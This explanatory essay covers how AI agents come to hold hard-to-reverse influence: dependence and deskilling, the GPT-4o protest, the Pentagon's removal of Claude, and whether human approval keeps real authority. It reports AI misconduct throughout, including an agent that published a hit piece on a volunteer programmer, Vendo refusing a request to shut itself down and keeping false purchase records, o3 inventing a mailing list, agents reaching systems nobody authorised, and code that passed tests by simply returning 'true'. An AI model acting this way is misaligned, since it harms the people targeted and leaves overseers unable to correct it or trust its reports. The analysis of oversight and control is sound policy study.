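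The person running the agent eventually came forward anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator's claims that they gave the agent very little guidance, often telling it "you respond, dont ask me", and did not read the attack before it appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The operator kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

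The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated machine to protect their personal data, which is sensible under the rule of least privilege. However, this also meant that no known person or firm had a reputation at stake in what the agent did. The operator could abandon the name MJ Rathbun and start again under another, but Shambaugh, the subject of the post, could not easily abandon his own name. He asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record.

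Withdrawing a model would not have reliably stopped the agent either, because the operator switched between several models from different companies. An agent can have its own account that names a person responsible for the agent. A hosting service that required this could contact the operator after the first complaint.

### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some people announced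 they had cancelled their subscriptions.

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return. It was back by 13 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier technology, and called the sudden withdrawal a mistake.

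OpenAI only partly reversed course. It kept GPT-5 as the main model and restored GPT-4o only for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to it, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time of the protest, so even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

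Attachment was only part of the reason for the protest. Some users objected because the change broke their working routines, and others suspected that OpenAI was moving them to cheaper models. Still, users who valued GPT-4o put pressure on OpenAI, and the model stayed in ChatGPT for about six months longer than the company had planned. That pressure gave GPT-4o a form of retained power without the model needing to do anything.

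Advance notice would probably have reduced the disruption. Platformer argues that companies should give users at least several months to change models, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. But notice doesn't remove users' attachment to a model. Anthropic announced the retirement of three Claude 3 models two months before shutting them off, and about 200 people still attended a mock funeral for Claude 3 in San Francisco.

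The exception for catastrophic harm may be hardest to use when a model is popular. In June 2026 Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. The model had been public for only a few days, so few people could have become attached to it. If a company discovered a serious danger in a model that millions of people had confided in for a year, it would face much more pressure to keep the model running.

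### What can stay with people

Keeping accounts in the firm's name is the cheapest protection. If Robin writes from an address on the tea shop's own domain, the owner keeps the mailbox and its history when Robin leaves. She should also control the recovery details for every social media account. The AI Village's 2026 fundraiser used a less durable arrangement. Its page belonged to a profile named after Claude Opus 4.6, one version of one company's product. The donations went through the platform to Doctors Without Borders, so the agents never held the money.

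A record of contacts should come from actual messages and orders, because an agent's own account of whom it knows can be wrong. While planning an event in 2025, OpenAI's o3 mentioned a 93-person mailing list that had never existed, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and four agents spent four days trying to recover its contents, although people repeatedly told them there were none. The tea shop's record should also list promises and favours, such as the potter's thirty days' credit, since the owner may not otherwise know about them.

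For the few relationships that matter most, a person should know the other side directly. If the owner talks to each of her ten main suppliers for 20 minutes every three months, that takes about 13 hours a year. Robin's emails could also include the owner's phone number and an AI label like the one suggested for Mona's. That would have little effect on Robin's daily work, but suppliers would know whom to call if Robin disappeared.

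The AI Village's two events show how useful such a person can be. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked on Twitter for someone to host the first one, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. None of the original agents was involved in the second, in June 2026, but Schiavo still knew how to run an event in San Francisco. She offered the new agents two venues and signed the rental agreement for the one they chose.

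The second event also tested a sudden handover, because Fable 5 was one of its organisers and Anthropic suspended the model just before the event. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), a summary written by an AI, reports that the remaining agents continued with the materials Fable 5 had prepared. Earlier that week Schiavo had asked the agents to remove duplication from their shared files, and they had reduced their plans to one operating document, which probably helped. Only 15 people came, out of more than 70 who had said they would, but nothing in the summary suggests that Fable 5's absence was the reason.

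### Does a handover destroy the value?

The main objection is that customers and suppliers value continuity. They may not want to start again with a new agent, and an owner who keeps replacing agents could lose the benefits of their good work.

Some loss is likely, but the owner can reduce it. Suppose ten suppliers each give the tea shop a 5% discount on $2,000 of goods a month because they like dealing with Robin. That saves the shop $1,000 a month. If Robin suddenly becomes unavailable and its replacement needs six months to win the discounts back, the handover costs $6,000. If the owner had already secured seven of the discounts in writing for those six months, only three would be at risk, and the cost would fall to $1,800. Having Robin spend a month introducing its successor might reduce the cost further.

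An AI can also hand over its work more completely than a person can. A sales representative who leaves takes years of unrecorded impressions with them, and some clients may follow. The owner can give Robin's successor every message Robin sent, and even keep the name. Suppliers should still hear about a change of model if it affects how the agent behaves. OpenAI also faced complaints about this because GPT-5 automatically chose which version answered each question, and Altman promised that ChatGPT would show users which model had responded.

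OpenAI says that feedback about what people liked in GPT-4o led it to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. By January, only a small share of users still chose GPT-4o, which suggests that many people accepted a replacement, though some may have given up or left.

The objection is strongest where the persona is part of what the business sells. Most customers wouldn't notice if Andon Labs changed the model behind Luna, but if it replaced Luna with a human manager, the shop could no longer call itself San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique. Luna wrote that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI and that such curiosity wouldn't sustain a three-year lease, so the loss might be smaller than the publicity suggests.

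## When does an AI become too costly to remove?

A business owner may be unable to replace her AI agent because nobody else knows how the work gets done. This can happen even if she has kept every supplier's phone number and the agent has very few permissions.

Suppose a food distributor has an AI agent plan its deliveries. The agent can read the orders and save files in one folder, and a person sends the finished plan to the drivers every morning. The agent can't spend money or contact anyone. Over two years, it writes dozens of small programs that turn orders into routes. It also keeps notes, for example that one school takes deliveries only before eight and that the tall vans don't fit under a certain bridge. The planner who used to do the job has left, and her successor has only ever checked the agent's plans.

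| What changed | Permission the agent needed | What the distributor no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the routing programs | Saving files in one folder | Someone who understands the programs |
| The agent kept the notes | Saving files in one folder | Someone who knows the exceptions |
| Staff stopped planning routes | None | Staff who are in practice |

The distributor can delete the agent's login in a minute, but the vans would have no routes the next morning. The agent had the same permissions two years earlier, but the withholding test would have given a different result then, because the old planner could have planned the routes herself in a few hours.

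An AI can become hard to remove without trying to. This agent only did its job well, and the distributor made a series of reasonable decisions to let it. The arguments about power-seeking concern a different case, in which agents gather power because it helps them reach a goal.

### Bainbridge's warning about automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the same problem in industrial plants where a machine ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong. An experienced operator could move the process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one made it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching the machine may be inexperienced again.

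Knowledge fades too, and Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without practice would do little to replace it. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Emergencies also require more skill than usual, and operators have lost some of theirs through lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

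She also worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. The distributor already has this problem, because its old planner could have spotted a bad route from experience that her successor lacks. But the distributor has more time to respond than a power plant does. A planner who has forgotten the exceptions can spend an evening phoning customers, so losing the notes would hurt more than losing quick reactions.

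### Do people really lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The paper compares 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations.

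The comparison was not randomised, and the two groups of patients differed in sex and other ways. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for some of these differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which can strongly affect how many they find.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

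| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their results are not very informative. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is consistent with a small decline but probably not with one as large as in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. So the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is still weak.

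The evidence is stronger that people learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the half with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. They had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill someone needs to take over when an AI's code breaks. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which published its own summary of the result. The company sells coding agents, so the finding goes against its commercial interest.

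How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
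| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may already have been better learners. But the people who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar trade-off among 55 students. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on three programming tasks, against 69% for those with ordinary web search. When asked about the tasks 48 hours later, the ChatGPT users scored 39% and the others 52%. The gap was almost the same immediately after the tasks, so the ChatGPT users had learned less rather than forgotten faster. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in tasks such as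 mathematics and reading. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, those who had used AI did worse and gave up more often once it was removed.

People may also stop wanting to practise. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there. Many programmers now prefer not to work without AI. From August 2025, METR paid 57 developers $50 an hour to do their own work and randomly chose which tasks they had to do without AI (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had paid $150 an hour in its earlier study, so the lower pay may explain some of this reluctance.

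In Vella and Blincoe's survey, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of software engineers reported spending less time writing code, and their effort had shifted towards checking it. Checking has become a bottleneck at some firms, and it depends on knowledge that people used to gain by writing code.

### What removal costs

The distributor can estimate its dependence in money. Suppose each day without proper routes costs it $20,000 in spoiled food and lost orders, and staff would need 30 days to work out the routes and exceptions again:

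*30 days × $20,000 = $600,000*

If the distributor had written down the exceptions and rehearsed planning without the agent, staff might need only 3 days:

*3 days × $20,000 = $60,000*

Both figures are based on the company losing the full $20,000 every day until it recovers. If the work came back steadily, the cost would be about half as much.

An agent becomes too costly to remove when removing it costs more than putting up with whatever is wrong with it. The table compares the two over one year, looking only at money:

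| What is wrong with the agent | Cost of keeping it for a year | If removal costs $600,000 | If removal costs $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes $100 a day | $36,500 | Keep | Keep |
| Has a 5% chance of causing a $5 million accident | $250,000 on average | Keep | Remove |
| Wastes $1,000 a day | $365,000 | Keep | Remove |
| Wastes $2,000 a day | $730,000 | Remove | Remove |

In the two middle rows, the unprepared distributor keeps an agent it would otherwise remove. The accident is the more worrying case because the distributor would knowingly run a serious risk, possibly to other people, to avoid a month of disruption.

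### Depending on one supplier

Economists call the cost of changing suppliers a switching cost. A supplier that knows its customer would lose $600,000 by leaving can charge up to $200,000 more a year for three years before leaving becomes cheaper. If leaving costs $60,000, the limit is $20,000 a year. Preparing to remove the agent therefore has value even if the distributor never does so. Customers can sometimes foresee these price increases, so suppliers may offer low prices at first to win them. The customer therefore has to compare total costs over several years.

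The supplier can also change the rules of use or withdraw the model. This gives the supplier, not the AI, power over the customer. The distributor could reduce that power by running a model on its own computers, but it would still depend on whatever information that model had about the school and the bridge.

The US military faced this question in 2026. Anthropic had won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and its model Claude became the first that the Pentagon approved for classified networks. The company refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early March, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. A memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove its products, with exemptions only for critical work that had no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove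 Anthropic AI technology*.

Replacing Claude at the Pentagon was harder than deleting it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told CNBC, "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop" (The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that staff went back to Excel for some searches of large data sets. Maven, an intelligence and targeting platform, relied on prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Claude Code. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some users delayed the change, and others prepared to return to Claude once the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over.

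The 180 days ended on 2 September. Nine days later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. That was late, but much faster than the contractor had estimated, and many of the people who had predicted trouble also preferred Claude. The Pentagon had the money and authority to force the change, which a food distributor with one planner lacks. It was also replacing Claude with models from other AI companies, so it reduced its dependence on Anthropic but not necessarily on AI.

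### When someone asked an agent to hand over control

While Fortune staff were testing Vendo, the Andon Labs agent that took orders from journalists before a conference, one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. According to Lichtenberg, it refused. When Lukas Petersson heard this, he speculated that AI might one day develop a self-preservation instinct and said with a smile that this "might be great news".

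The refusal is poor evidence of any such instinct. The staff member was a customer, not Vendo's principal, and colleagues were trying to break Vendo with requests for items such as firearms. An agent that shut down whenever a customer asked would be easy to sabotage. Vendo would have done better to pass the request to Andon Labs for a decision. Andon Labs should also be able to stop Vendo from outside, whether or not Vendo agrees.

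Stopping Vendo would not have completed the handover, though. Whoever took over would have started with Vendo's false record of its purchases, so many guests could have gone without their supplies even if Vendo had cooperated fully.

### What the remedies cost

The distributor has four main ways to make removal cheaper. The costs below are illustrative:

| Remedy | Cost per year | What it leaves unprotected |
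|---|---|---|
| Records people can read | $2,400, for a planner to check them four hours a month at $50 an hour | Staff may not be able to act on them |
| Running without the agent | $20,000, for one day a quarter that costs $5,000 in slower deliveries | Exceptions that don't come up on those days |
| A second system | $12,000, for another supplier's agent at $1,000 a month | People's own skill |
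| Staff who keep the skill | $18,000, for a fifth of the time of a planner who earns $90,000 | The planner may leave |

Records and rehearsals together cost $22,400 a year. If they cut the cost of a sudden removal from $600,000 to $60,000, they pay for themselves when the yearly chance of a sudden removal is above about 4%. That chance includes removals the distributor doesn't choose, such as Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June.

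The agent can write most of the records itself, but a person should test them by planning a day's deliveries from the records alone. The agent may also have to make some decisions in simpler ways. Bainbridge pointed out that if people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that people can follow, even when that is less efficient. The distributor might have to accept slightly longer routes that a planner can explain.

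Rehearsals work only if the AI is really off. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and stricter instructions lowered this only to about 25%. The Polish centres avoided the problem by switching the AI off automatically. But their doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the fall, rehearsing one day a quarter may be far too little to preserve a skill, though it would still show the distributor which exceptions nobody remembers.

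A second system is the best protection against a supplier raising its prices or suddenly withdrawing. It has to do some real work, perhaps a tenth of the routes, so that staff discover its faults before they need it. If it relies on the first agent's notes, it will repeat any errors in them.

Keeping a skilled planner is the most direct remedy, and it doesn't require banning AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025. Among newer users who qualified for a major contest that prohibits AI, those whose practice had shifted more towards AI-assisted patterns tended to do better in the contest. Qualification may have screened out people who let AI replace their practice, so this doesn't show that AI improves skill in general. But it does suggest that employers can use occasional tests without AI to find out whose skill doesn't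 depend on it.

### When every company depends on AI

The distributor could also recover faster by hiring a planner from a competitor. But if every distributor has used agents for ten years, there may be no planners left to hire, and removing agents from the whole industry would be much harder than removing them from one company.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so. Each company or government replaces people because AI is cheaper or better, and those that hold back fall behind. Changes in one area speed up changes in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit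 automated firms. The result could be an existential catastrophe without any AI seizing power or a single breakthrough in what AI can do.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument treats technology as if it developed by its own logic. In that argument, feedback loops only ever make the problem worse, and society drifts towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. Expectations can also change events, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money. If enough companies feared dependence on AI, they might decide to keep their skilled staff before it was too late. Jedlička accepts that societies can become locked in to a technology, but disputes that this would happen unopposed.

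The Pentagon's experience gives each side some support. A political conflict led to the removal of a deeply embedded AI in about half a year, against the wishes of many of its users. But the conflict was over one company's terms, and the replacement was also AI. For the opposition Jedlička expects to succeed, organisations would have to accept slower or more expensive work while their competitors kept using agents. They would also need people who could still do the work themselves, like the Pentagon staff who went back to Excel.

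## Does human approval keep authority with humans?

The food distributor's new planner must approve the agent's routes every morning before any van leaves. But she can't plan the routes herself, she sees only the plan that the agent recommends, and the drivers are waiting, so she approves it unless something looks obviously wrong. Many approvals could end up this way, with a person signing off but the AI making the decision in practice, because it knows more and chooses what the person sees.

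### Formal and real authority

Economists have described this problem in human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. For example, a company's shareholders have formal authority over its board, but the board may depend on the executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

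In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that all look alike at first. Each may or may not find out what the projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks the best one for her. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because at least one project would be very bad for her and she can't tell which. He therefore has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't, even though she could overrule him. He also chooses which facts to pass on to her.

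Leaving out the cost of her time, the decision is worth this much to her on average:

*value = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B*

B is the value of her best project, E is the chance that she finds out which one it is, and e is the chance that he knows his. The last term, α (alpha), is the share of B that she gets on average from his favourite, so it measures how well their interests match. Suppose an AI agent takes the subordinate's place, B is $1,000 and e is 95%:

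| Chance that the boss knows enough to judge | Decisions the AI effectively makes | Value to her if α = 0.9 | Value to her if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19% | $971 | $857 |
| 20% | 76% | $884 | $428 |
| 2% | 93% | $858 | $299 |

She loses little by approving the AI's recommendations without looking if they suit her, but she loses most of the value if they don't. She approves just as many proposals in both cases, so she can't tell from her approval record which case she is in. α can be low even if the AI has no hostile goals. For example, a route planner that minimises fuel might keep recommending plans that annoy the distributor's best customer.

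Aghion and Tirole find that a boss loses real authority when she has too many subordinates or too little time. The more urgent the decision, the more likely she is to approve it without a proper check. They also suggest that a subordinate might delay a proposal the boss would dislike until she has no time to examine it. An AI agent could have the same effect without planning to, by asking for approval at the last minute.

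In Aghion and Tirole's model, losing control has a benefit, because people work harder on proposals when they don't expect to be overruled. A firm even does best when the boss has somewhat more subordinates than she can properly supervise. This reason for loose supervision seems much weaker for AI agents, since there is little reason to think an agent stops looking for good routes because the planner rejected an earlier one.

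### How often people say yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they approve carelessly, because most requests are probably harmless. If 97 in every 100 were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

A research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. All the testers had the formal authority to reject it, but only 143, or 13.6%, did. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

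The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a new setting in which an automated check decides instead of the user. That setting has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

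Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to understand than a technical command, and rejecting a plan changes everything that follows. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* includes a first-hand account from a user who often didn't understand what Claude Code wanted to do or why, got annoyed by the repeated requests, and gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

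Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that such habits develop with experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work from an instruction until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, however, described the experienced users as not intervening much more often. They still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the data can't show whether they were watching.

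The same study examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 67% of actions in complex work, where their judgement was probably most useful, compared with 87% in the simplest tasks. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see reviews that happened later in customers' own systems.

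Claude Code also influences decisions by choosing which options to present. When it stopped work on its own, the most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. If the best approach isn't among them, the user may never consider it.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that agents need more than a person in the loop. They examine auditing work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent. All three take time, so people have to decide which work to spend it on.

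### Reviewing 400 decisions a day

Suppose an agent makes 400 decisions a day for the distributor, such as which supplier to use or whether to refund a customer, and a person needs three minutes to judge each one.

*400 × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours*

Nobody can review all 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, which would allow 72 seconds for each with no breaks. If the software sends the reviewer only the 5% with the largest consequences, she has 20 decisions a day.

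*20 × 3 minutes = 60 minutes = 1 hour*

The table adds the yearly cost, assuming 250 working days and a reviewer who earns $50 an hour:

| What people review | Decisions a day | Hours a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | 20 | $250,000 |
| The 5% with the largest consequences | 20 | 1 | $12,500 |
| The same 5%, and 10 of the others at random | 30 | 1.5 | $18,750 |

The random checks are worth the extra half hour. If one in twenty of the smaller decisions is faulty, ten checks a day have about a 40% chance of finding at least one fault on the first day and about a 92% chance within five days. The agent will already have acted, so these checks suit decisions that the distributor can reverse. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss reverses the decision only if the loss is larger than the cost of reversing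 it.

This kind of review leaves most decisions to the agent, but it isn't rubber-stamping, because the person decides in advance which ones matter to her. She can also set rules for routine cases while she has time to think, as the security staff did for the agent defending their network. As with changes to code, ordinary software, not the agent, should choose which decisions she sees, based on their cost, how hard they are to reverse and how many other people they affect. Handing the remaining decisions to a second AI doesn't solve the problem if that AI is as easy to persuade as the AI chief executive in Project Vend.

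For the 20 decisions she reviews, the planner needs information that didn't come from the agent, so a second recommendation from the agent won't help much. She could phone one driver a day and ask whether the route makes sense, or check the agent's claim about a supplier against the supplier's own price list. In the model, the boss gets real authority only by finding things out for herself.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates, but they warn that the count misses proposals a subordinate never makes because he expects a refusal. An AI agent might also have very few proposals rejected because it has learned what its owner rejects, and that would be a sign that the owner's authority is working. The research company's test is better. The distributor could slip one bad proposal a week into the planner's queue and count how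 many she catches. If she approves nearly all of them, her approval is a formality.

### Why competition might remove the approver

Even a good system of approval takes time and money, so a company may do better without it. The writer Gwern makes the best-known version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives people information and leaves the action to them, as a map app does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that users want results rather than advice, so they will prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse.

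The economic part of the argument depends on the slowest step. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can never make the system more than twice as fast. Removing the person therefore becomes more valuable as the AI improves. In the distributor's case, suppose the agent needs one minute per decision and a later model needs six seconds, while a review still takes three minutes. If decisions happen one after another, the average time per decision is:

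| What people review | Agent needs 1 minute | Agent needs 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 4 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| 5% of decisions | 1.15 minutes | 0.25 minutes |
| Nothing | 1 minute | 0.1 minutes |

Dropping full review makes a company four times as fast with the slower agent and 31 times as fast with the faster one. Reviewing only 5% of the work closes most of this gap, but with the faster agent, a company that reviews nothing is still 2.5 times as fast as one that reviews 5%. That difference matters a great deal in share trading but hardly at all to a distributor whose vans leave once a day.

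People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern gives the example of a form of chess in which each player has a computer. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mostly help to prepare the openings. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so software can practise it endlessly. People may remain useful for much longer in decisions that lack both, such as which customer to disappoint.

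Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect or which experiment to run learns more efficiently. And an agent can always choose to just give advice, so in principle it can match any tool. One reply is that current models get much of their ability from learning to predict existing text, which involves no action in the world.

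Andon Labs has built its business on a similar prediction. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on its investor's website, includes the sentence "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, the founders argue that economic incentives will push businesses to operate without human oversight as models improve, so someone should study such organisations now. When the company promised that no worker's livelihood at Andon Market would depend on an AI's judgement alone, it added "For now", and according to Blooloop it expects people "will not be able to stay in the loop".

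Andon Labs' own shops are weak evidence for this so far, because its staff still approved Luna's significant purchases and reviewed the dismissal, and the businesses were losing money. Software companies provide better evidence. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes StrongDM, where agents both write and test the software. The company built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs and runs thousands of test scenarios an hour against them, far more than people could. But an agent's code can pass a test without doing what users need. In one crude case, the code just returned "true".

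### The case for bounded services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get very broad capabilities from many AI services, each doing a particular task with limited resources and time. Some of these services would develop new ones. No single system would need to hold long-term goals or control the whole process, so a highly capable AI industry would not need a highly powerful agent.

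The distributor could divide its work this way, with one service forecasting orders, another planning routes, and ordinary software rejecting any plan that sent a tall van under the low bridge. Each service would stop when it delivered its result, and the distributor would keep the list of exceptions in its own files. The planner still couldn't plan routes as well as the AI, but she could replace any service without losing the others. The systems in DARPA's contest did something similar on a much harder task, finding flaws and writing patches while people decided what to install.

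The division has drawbacks. A route planner that can ask the school whether 8:30 would be acceptable will sometimes find a better route than one that works only from a list. The distributor could let the service send questions to its staff, but each question takes up someone's time. For long projects with many surprises, such as building a warehouse, the people who connect the services might end up doing most of the management.

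The forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that the methods used to build bounded services could also produce general agents. It quotes Drexler as saying that he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted. His model shows that companies can do a lot without giving one agent broad power, but not that they will choose to work that way. In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents reached systems that nobody had authorised them to use, so withholding a power from an agent limits it only if the restriction is effectively enforced.

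### Who pays for unreviewed decisions?

Competition also favours approval if mistakes cost the company more than delays do. An AI agent has no money of its own, so somebody else has to pay for the harm it causes. Aghion and Tirole cite a legal argument that fits this case well, which is that a boss who can intervene directly should also be responsible when the subordinate can't afford to pay for the damage.

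An insurer can put a price on that responsibility. Suppose it charges the distributor $30,000 a year less if a person reviews the largest 5% of decisions. The review costs $12,500, so a competitor that skips it is $17,500 a year worse off unless the extra speed earns more than that. Reviewing all 400 decisions would cost $250,000, which is more than the discount, so this kind of insurance supports selective review but not human review of every decision. The insurer could also ask for the results of the planted-proposal test, since otherwise it might be giving the discount to a distributor whose reviewers sign off on decisions without checking them.

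Some laws require a person regardless of cost. Regulators still require two pilots on large passenger jets, although autopilots have flown airliners for decades and Gwern doubts that human pilots still make flights safer overall. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the move to agents in some fields, but he expects the economic pressure to continue.

Badly designed liability rules could weaken human approval. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for making liability depend on real as well as formal authority. Directors or parent companies would then be more liable if they oversaw fewer activities. Applied to AI, this rule could reward a company for having one person review 400 requests a day, because she would have too little real authority to be held liable. Holding the company responsible whether or not anyone reviewed the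 decision would remove that incentive.

Liability also requires someone to sue. AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* describes future organisations run largely or entirely by AI, whose human founders stay hidden and escape the consequences of any misdeeds. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, was already in roughly that position. An AI-run organisation would still need a bank account, a hosting service and usually suppliers who give it credit. If those companies refused to deal with any AI-run business that couldn't name a responsible person and show proof of insurance, founders who stayed hidden would lose most of their trade.
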